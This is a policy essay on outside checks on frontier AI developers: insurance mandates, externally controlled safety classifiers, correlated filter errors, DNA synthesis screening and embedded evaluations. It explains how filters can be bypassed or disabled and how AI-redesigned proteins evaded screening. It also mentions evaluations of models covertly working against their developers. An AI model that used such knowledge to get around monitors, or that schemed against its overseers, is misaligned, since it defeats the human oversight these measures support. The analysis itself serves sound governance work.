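A liability insurer pays compensation when its customer harms someone, whereas a cloud company that owns part of a developer profits when the developer grows quickly. To use the insurer's incentive, Weil (2026) proposes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, and that the insurers judge how safe each developer is.

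Weil, a law professor, argues that a licensed IVO that certifies a dangerous model may lose its reputation and eventually its licence but keeps the fee, whereas an insurer that makes the same mistake pays the claims out of its own capital. An insurer that exaggerates the risk loses the customer to a cheaper rival. Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when electrical faults burned down buildings. Manufacturers pay for its tests today. Weil thinks this still works because buyers are usually the ones a fault would hurt, so they want honest tests. Frontier AI could harm many people who never bought it, so its customers have less reason to insist on safety.

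Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to decide which models are safe. A policy would last a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, a release of model weights or an unexpected ability would trigger a new assessment. Insurers could employ their own specialists or hire an evaluator, who would then answer to an insurer with money at stake.

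The developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premium, so some of the pressure towards leniency would remain. The prospect of paying claims should counteract that pressure for common harms, but much less for rare ones. An insurer that charges half what it should for a 1% yearly risk has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

Insurance also depends on liability law, because an insurer pays only for harm that its customer is legally required to compensate. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) make this point against the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause others.

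### How an insurer could influence a developer

An insurer has several ways to influence its customers:

- It selects them, and can turn away a developer with a poor safety record.
- It sets the price, and can charge less where it finds good safeguards. It can also leave the developer to pay the first part of any loss.
- It attaches conditions, such as a properly sealed test environment or strong protection for the model's weights.
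- It monitors the developer while the policy runs and can demand repairs.
- It can refuse to renew the policy, or refuse a claim if the developer broke the conditions.

An insurer's refusal to provide cover is powerful where a business cannot operate without it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo. However, governments made that decision, and it relied on the ports' existing rule. A frontier developer can release a model without liability insurance, so an insurer's refusal would have little force without an insurance mandate.

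Insurance pricing can reward a developer for adding safeguards. For example, if a developer buys a policy that pays up to $1 billion, and the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, the fair premium is $10 million a year before the insurer's costs and profit. A safeguard that halves the chance of a claim also halves the fair premium, saving the developer $5 million a year if the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the price.

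If the same accident could cause $1 trillion of harm, the policy would still pay only $1 billion, or 0.1% of the damage, so the premium would stay at $10 million a year. The expected harm would be $10 billion a year. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of that harm a year but save the developer only $5 million in premiums. If the safeguard cost $50 million a year, the premium savings alone would not justify buying it, even though it would prevent a hundred times its cost in expected harm.

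A higher limit would help only a little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, or 2% of the harm in this example. The developer could also lose its own assets, which are now large. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price in November 2026. But its share price would probably collapse after a disaster of that size, leaving much less for the victims.

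Weil accepts that premiums cannot cover such extreme risks and suggests several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. All frontier developers could share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes, which would give each a reason to care about its rivals' safeguards.

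Experience with nuclear power casts some doubt on the last idea. Congress added a similar rule for reactor operators in 1975, but Trout notes that the operators did not set up an effective body to police each other until after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

Weil also argues that precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as containment and protection against theft, would reduce the extreme risks too. This is plausible for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it can do great damage, because the insurer would get no warning from smaller claims.

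### Moral hazard and the sceptics' case

Insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's conditions and inspections increase a developer's care by more than moral hazard reduces it. Insurers have the most room to do this when a developer already takes too little care, for example because it is racing its competitors or could not pay for a disaster.

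Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers will make the effort. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches, ransomware and similar incidents. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand this market. The government hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, and would give discounts to companies that adopted them.

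The market grew, but most insurers based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. Closely inspecting a large company's systems is expensive, and insurers competing for a new market had little reason to pay for it. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old claims a poor guide to new risks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop the same way, because AI systems are even harder to assess and change even faster. They want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests directly.

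Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund his paper. He accepts that insurers often fail to reduce harm and tries to identify when they succeed. The evidence he collects is mixed:

- One study found strong evidence that car insurance led to moral hazard.
- In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with and became 30% safer still.
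- Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful.
- Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

He concludes that insurers do the most good where a few large customers could cause rare and severe accidents. An insurer cannot wait to learn about such a risk from claims, because the first one might bankrupt it, and with so few customers it can study each one closely. Frontier developers fit this description, though an oil spill is much easier to model than a loss of control over an AI system.

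Trout would therefore limit a mandate to the few most advanced developers and to named catastrophic risks, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure, and developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. He thinks a mandate that covered many companies for small, everyday harms would do little good, because insurers would spread their attention thinly and the biggest developers would insure themselves.

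Insurers are unlikely to offer such policies willingly. They have indicated to Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might be available for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and he expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The government would then have to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or force insurance companies to pool the risk in a joint underwriting association.

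Trout argues that even crude premiums, based only on a developer's size and the scale of its business, would help discourage a reckless race by making rapid growth more expensive. This effect would probably be small. If premiums were 10% of the coverage limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, less than 2% of Anthropic's average annual spending commitment to Amazon. The insurer's conditions on how the developer works would matter more than the price.

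### The record in other industries

Weil credits insurers with building the inspection systems for steam boilers and pressure vessels. He gives no figures for explosions before and after inspections began, so the example is stronger evidence that insurers will inspect dangerous machinery than that their inspections prevented accidents.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects nuclear power plants and charges more for those with worse results. Its ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. Later data showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

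After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and attributes a good part of the decline to insurers.

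It is hard to say how much insurers contributed to nuclear safety, because a federal regulator could also revoke an operator's licence and the whole industry feared that another accident would end nuclear power. The Three Mile Island accident also happened while American Nuclear Insurers was already covering operators. The nuclear record is good evidence that insurers can assess a rare danger and add to a strong regulator's work, but weak evidence that they could replace the regulator.

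Workplace injuries also fell after American states made employers clearly liable for them in the 1910s and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates dropped by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery probably explains some of the improvement, but the case supports Trout's view that insurers do more to prevent harm when liability is clear. When victims have to prove negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay lawyers than to improve safety.

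The two sides disagree about what counts as success in cyber insurance. Trout points out that the business has been profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which led to about $3 billion in insured losses, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. But this figure doesn't measure their customers' security, and the insurers reduced their own losses with low coverage limits and many exclusions. Trout blames the pandemic for the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation.

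Cyber insurers have since improved their practice. According to Trout, they now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and agree on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He gives no figures to show that this made breaches rarer.

### What insurers cover now

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps the market as of May 2026. It compares 55 threats, from false answers to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions: 14 policies or extensions written for AI, six older types of business insurance, and six exclusions. Three people independently judged, from public documents, whether each product covered each threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or did not address it. They settled disagreements by discussion.

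Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 had no public position. Among the other 461, the products covered the threat in 52.7%, left it unclear in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%. The 52.7% is probably too high, and Leung and colleagues call it an upper bound, because they counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, without seeing the contracts. The percentages also don't measure how much an insurer would pay, and most of the policies suit businesses that use AI rather than the companies that train frontier models.

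The cover also matches actual incidents poorly. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat in a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study's records contained no incidents of it. Insurers seem to have started with risks they could define and measure.

Many insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies. CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and by July it was drafting another for AI agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may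 never apply the exclusions they have secured. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to do so.

Clear exclusions end the confusion over "silent" cover, where an insurer might have to pay under an older policy for an AI accident it didn't consider when setting the price. But an insurer that excludes a risk loses its reason to reduce it.

Frontier developers have little cover for the size of their business. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

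Both developers have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Google, Meta and Microsoft already use them for some of their risks. A captive can be a sensible way to put money aside, but it adds no outside judgement. The developer would choose the insurer's managers and bear its losses, so the same commercial pressure would affect both the developer and the insurer.

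The greatest difficulty for insurers is that thousands of their customers may rely on the same model. Home insurance works because most houses do not burn down in the same year, but a fault in a shared model could lead to claims from all those customers at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this accumulated risk.

Catastrophe bonds might bring in more money. An insurer or a large company sells a bond to investors, who earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The seller then uses that money to pay for the damage. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used such bonds to cover earthquake risk.

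Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has created a catastrophe bond for AI because the industry has not agreed on what should trigger a payout. An earthquake bond can use magnitude, but the length of an outage at an AI company, or its decision to withdraw a model, may have little to do with the resulting losses. A bond triggered by either might pay too little after a serious accident or pay out after a harmless one. Even a successful AI bond would be a weak safeguard, because it would spread the cost of a disaster among investors who had no power to inspect the developer. Leung and colleagues expect simpler arrangements to come first, such as contracts that assign some losses to the developer and mutual pools in particular industries, and they place a government guarantee last.

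### Reliance on the developer's disclosures

A cyber insurer usually starts with a long application form that asks, for example, whether the company encrypts its data and has a plan for dealing with an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company can truthfully say it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. A frontier developer could likewise report that it monitors its agents without mentioning that the monitoring misses some of them.

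If an applicant makes a false statement about something important, the insurer can often rescind the policy, which cancels it as though it had never existed. This gives applicants a reason to be truthful. But the insurer may discover the falsehood only after an accident, and rescission could then leave the victims without compensation. A mandatory scheme could require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer, which would give the insurer a stronger reason to check the applicant's statements before selling the policy.

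Insurers know little about the AI risks they are covering. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, whose organisers found that most answers about AI risk rested on opinion rather than data. Restricted access to models makes the risk harder to assess. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate models such as Anthropic's Mythos and had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Weil thinks that charging more for uncertainty would push developers to be more open. This would work only if developers needed insurance enough to accept inspections.

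Better records of past losses would help, but insurers have reasons not to create them. A victim's lawyers may be able to obtain a detailed incident report and use it to prove negligence. Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by cyber insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the companies that were attacked, so those companies learned less about how to prevent the next attack. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. Leung and colleagues found no published claims records detailed enough to show how losses develop under any of the AI policies they studied.

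Insurers could ask for their own inspections, and some already do something similar for smaller risks. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. For a frontier developer, an insurer could require a full AAL-2 audit or send in specialists from a group such as METR. The insurer would still depend on the same few experts as everyone else. According to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), one of AIUC's founders sits on METR's board and another used to work at Anthropic.

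The law can also discourage inspections because, as Trout notes, courts sometimes hold insurers liable when they take on serious safety work for a customer. A mandate could protect insurers that inspect in good faith and give them a right to see test results, incident records and internal systems. If insurers lacked that right, a developer could favour the one that asked the fewest questions.

A mutual would probably learn the most, because developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done for their inspection body. But developers would own the mutual and elect its board. Trout argues that no single company would control a mutual, which would stop one developer from excusing its own failures. This would do less to stop all the developers from agreeing on lenient conditions, since they share commercial pressure. A joint underwriting association would be more independent because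 insurance companies would own it, though Trout expects it to charge more and have worse relations with developers.

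## Classifiers and screening run outside the developer

An insurer or auditor examines a developer's safeguards from time to time, whereas a classifier can check every request as it arrives. Many AI services use one classifier to check the user's prompt before it reaches the model and another to check the answer before it reaches the user. The second classifier can catch dangerous instructions in the answer when a disguised request gets past the first. Because the model produces its answer a few words at a time, the second classifier can also stop an answer partway through.

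A classifier is separate from the model it guards, so the developer doesn't have to own it. Another party could train it, host it, set its threshold or control the off switch, and each role would give that party a different kind of power.

### Four points of control

Whoever trains the classifier chooses the examples that define what counts as dangerous. An outside trainer can use knowledge that the developer lacks, such as a government's classified understanding of weapons. But attackers keep changing their methods, and much of the evidence about new attacks is in the developer's records. An outside trainer without access to those records would soon be training against old attacks.

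The host runs the classifier on its own computers and keeps the logs, so it has first-hand evidence of what users try to do. It also receives users' private conversations, which adds to the security risks of outside access. Sending each request to a second company takes time. The developer still decides which requests to send and what its software does when the host's computers fail to respond. It could block every request, which would shut down the product, or let them all through unfiltered.

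The threshold determines how suspicious a request has to look before the system blocks it. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. With a strict threshold, the filter might block 95 of the dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones. With a looser threshold, it might block 80 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Under the strict setting, the developer would hear complaints from some of the users whose 9,000 extra harmless requests were blocked. Under the loose one, it would probably hear nothing about the 15 extra dangerous requests that were answered. Commercial pressure can easily influence the choice of threshold, so it would be especially useful for an outsider to control it. The outsider would also need to send regular test prompts to check that the developer was using the agreed setting.

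The company that operates the serving system can usually switch off an outside party's filter, or exempt a favoured customer from it, because it can send requests around the filter. A developer could design its software to withhold any answer the outside party had not approved, but its engineers could later remove that requirement. The outside party therefore needs a contract or law that forbids removal, and logs that would reveal it.

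### Who controls existing filters

| Arrangement | Who trains it or compiles it | Who hosts it | Who sets the threshold | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform's filter | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, with some choice for the customer | Cloud company, and some customers |
| Open-weight safety model | Usually an AI developer | Business deploying the model | That business | That business |
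| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Anthropic, using government indicators | Anthropic | Anthropic, after government feedback | Anthropic |
| Lists of known abuse material | Child-protection organisations | Company checking its files | The organisations choose the entries, and the company chooses how close a match must be | Company checking its files |

A cloud company that resells a developer's model can filter the prompts and answers that pass through its own servers. Microsoft's Azure, for example, checks both for several kinds of harm. Customers can adjust how severe the content must be before a filter acts, but have needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off entirely. The developer cannot turn off such filters for the cloud company's customers, but it can still serve its own customers without them. The cloud company may also own part of the developer, which would make it less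 independent.

Open-weight safety models are classifiers that anyone can download and run. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can add one and choose its own threshold. The classifier's developer cannot disable copies already downloaded. But the best-known examples come from AI developers, who built them on their own models: Meta's Llama Guard on Llama, Google's ShieldGemma on Gemma, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on gpt-oss. A business using gpt-oss-safeguard writes the policy that the classifier applies, so it can change the policy without retraining the classifier. These classifiers protect a hospital or school against misuse by its own users, but they don't stop a business that wants to misuse the model, because that business would leave the classifier out.

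The nuclear classifier is an unusual case in which a government agency supplied knowledge that a private company could not easily get. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* (2025) describes how the company built it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff first spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list, at a classification level that allowed them to share it, of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated test prompts, and the NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. They repeated this cycle to make the classifier more precise.

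In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts, so probably only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have nearly a one in ten chance of flagging none of 80. On live traffic, where real attempts to build a nuclear weapon are very rare, most of that classifier's alarms would be false.

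Anthropic saw false alarms after it began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing those events. The NNSA could not check this performance itself because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and gave the agency only synthetic prompts. The NNSA contributed to the classifier's standard, but Anthropic's account doesn't describe the agency having any say over how much traffic the classifier covers or whether it keeps running.

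Shared lists of known child sexual abuse material give an outside body firmer control over the standard. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation confirm that an image is illegal and convert it into a hash, a short code that identifies it. A company can then check its training data, users' uploads and the images its model produces against the list, without holding the original illegal images.

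A developer cannot remove an entry it finds inconvenient, but it can stop checking the lists. US law requires companies to report apparent abuse material they find, but not to search for it. Outsiders can also check public data against the lists without the developer's permission. In 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory used hashes to help find more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The lists are much less effective for newly generated images, which match no entries. Companies need a classifier to detect those, which again raises the question of who trains it and sets its threshold.

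### Filters that make the same mistakes

A second filter adds little if it misses the same requests as the first. This can happen even when different companies own them, because both filters may be built on the same open-weight model or trained on the same public collections of attacks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard it was 42%, compared with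 13%.

Buying from a different supplier reduces shared errors only a little. In the Hugging Face data, when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models had more similar errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Shared origins can be hard to detect. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

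These percentages do not carry over directly to a filter that can only allow or block. If two such filters are both wrong about a request, they have necessarily made the same mistake, so the important figure is how often both are wrong at once. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, offer a measure that can deal with this. Their score, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

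CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of dangerous requests. If they were independent, they would agree on 82% of those requests and both miss the same 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is 0.5 and both miss the same 5.5%. The most dangerous cases are those that have already passed the first filter, and the second lets through more than five times as many of them as its owner would expect if the filters were independent.

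Goel and colleagues first used the score to study models that grade other models. Nine judge models marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a clear link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

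They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is worrying for outside filters, because an owner who upgrades to a better base model may also give the filter more of the same blind spots as the system it checks.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark study, found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A filter can make some use of this by blocking a request when any one classifier flags it, instead of taking a vote, but it would also block many more harmless requests.

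None of these studies tested safety filters, and models that share misconceptions about law or science may still differ in which attacks they miss. The studies are good evidence against assuming that two filters are independent because different companies own them, but they don't show how much real filters overlap. Testers could measure that by running the same attacks against both filters and recording which ones get past each. Giving the outside filter different information, as the NNSA did, or a different method, such as hash matching, would probably reduce the overlap.

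### What an outside filter cannot see

An outside filter may receive only a single prompt and answer, while the developer knows much more about the person who sent it. A question about a laboratory technique looks different if the same account has asked fifty related questions or the company has already banned its owner once. Context can also help identify false alarms. Anthropic recognised that flagged conversations about the Middle East were harmless after a second step summarised several flagged conversations together.

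The developer may also hold the model's hidden reasoning, which can reveal an intention that the final answer conceals. It could share this reasoning and the account's history with an outside host, but doing so would further weaken privacy and security. A filter on the public product would still miss internal activity, such as the training run behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

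A person who uses an AI model to help make a dangerous virus would usually still have to buy DNA. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen the order without knowing whether an AI model was involved, and they need no access, data or permission from the model's developer. Of the safeguards that outsiders could own, this screening depends least on the developer. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), reports that IFP researchers and their partners assessed more than 200 other points where someone might interrupt a biological attack and found none as promising.

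Screening covers both the order and the customer. The DNA company's software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. It also translates the sequence into a protein and compares that, because different DNA can code for the same protein. Staff review the matches and check who the customer is, where they work and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

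A DNA company can use screening software made by another organization. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes two free systems. SecureDNA, which began at MIT, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so customers keep their designs secret and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in Geneva, offers open-source software.

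Screening coverage is incomplete, and the two available figures measure it differently, one by orders and the other by suppliers. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Both could be true if the largest suppliers screen and handle most of the orders, or if some suppliers screen without saying so. Even suppliers that screen may do it badly, and IFP reports that several red-team studies obtained hazardous sequences.

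IFP argues that screening can work without reaching every supplier, because a would-be attacker who can't tell which companies screen risks an investigation with each order. In its model, going from 10% to 20% coverage achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly after 50% to 60%. IFP aims to cover more than 80% of suppliers. These numbers come from assumptions about attackers' behavior that nobody can test directly, but the general pattern is plausible.

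The United States made screening a condition of federal research money on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified
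- verify its customers
- report flagged orders to federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

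NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and red-team both software and suppliers. This comes closer to outside ownership than anything that now governs a developer's own filters. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and it also houses CAISI, so a budget cut at NIST could weaken both model testing and DNA screening.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, relays a concern from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the rules apply to new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in use. IFP warns that a public list of suppliers that screen shows an attacker which companies to avoid, but the health department will publish one, according to CITI Program's *National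 Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Buyers need the list to comply, so the better remedy is to make every supplier screen.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June letter in favour of mandatory screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. A mandate would require little of their companies, since DNA companies would do the screening, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too.

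Zakaria and colleagues reported in June that the European Union and New Zealand were considering binding rules, while Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary. Many suppliers in Asia, Africa and Latin America had no explicit duty to screen. China matters most because it has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. IFP knows of one German company that began using a premium screening tool for this reason.

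AI can also weaken screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, October 2025) reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them. Thousands of these variants passed undetected, though the Microsoft-led team had designed them on computers and had not shown that they would work. The team developed a fix with screening companies and distributed it to DNA suppliers before publishing.

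The fix has held up fairly well. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four updated tools on short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and newer versions of the other two improved on their first results. Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may struggle to make a protein that both works and escapes updated screening. Several of the researchers work for companies that make DNA or screening software, but they report the differences between tools. They expect this kind of screening to fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Suppliers would then need software that predicts what a sequence does, as well as information about the customer and related orders.

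Developers could help by marking what their design tools produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's prototype watermark for AI-generated proteins. Screeners can use such marks but should not rely on them, because an attacker can choose a tool that doesn't add them.

DNA screening may become less independent of AI developers if suppliers use AI to check their customers. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. The lower cost could lead many small suppliers to start screening. But if they all use models from the same few developers, a false identity that gets past one supplier could get past the others.

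## Can an outsider learn enough without the developer's permission?

A DNA synthesis company needs nothing from an AI developer to screen its orders. Most of what outsiders want to know about a frontier developer is harder to learn, because the developer keeps the records of its training runs and unreleased models on its own computers. People who favour outside oversight disagree about how much evaluators can achieve when a developer invites them in.

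Apollo Research argues that evaluators need an employee's level of access, because the worst risks can arise inside the company long before a release. The developer has to agree to this access. Critics reply that the developer can also narrow or withdraw it, and so still controls what outsiders learn. Apollo shares some of this worry. It wrote in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

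### The terms of the 2026 programmes

Several evaluators have published the conditions they work under, which show how much control the developers kept. METR finished an eleven-week assessment inside Anthropic in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail.

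| Programme | Scope and length | Limits | What the evaluator may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research; August 12 to October 29 | Anthropic may redact any non-public information | Disclose that Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice; four months | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence; Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say | Explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
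| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations; six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | List the requests that OpenAI declined; give a board committee the full report and appeal to it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers one run, with agreed access | Choose its own searches and experiments within that run |
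| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Publish findings as the work progresses |

OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair reasons to turn someone away, given the leaks through outsiders in recent years. But a developer could also use a veto to exclude a known critic. Requiring the developer to give the evaluator a written reason, which the evaluator could publish, would make that harder.

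The attestation rule covers what evaluators hear in conversation. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it could also leave readers knowing that something is missing without knowing what it is.

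Apollo may not hear such a remark. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee with embarrassing news would probably keep quiet under those conditions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

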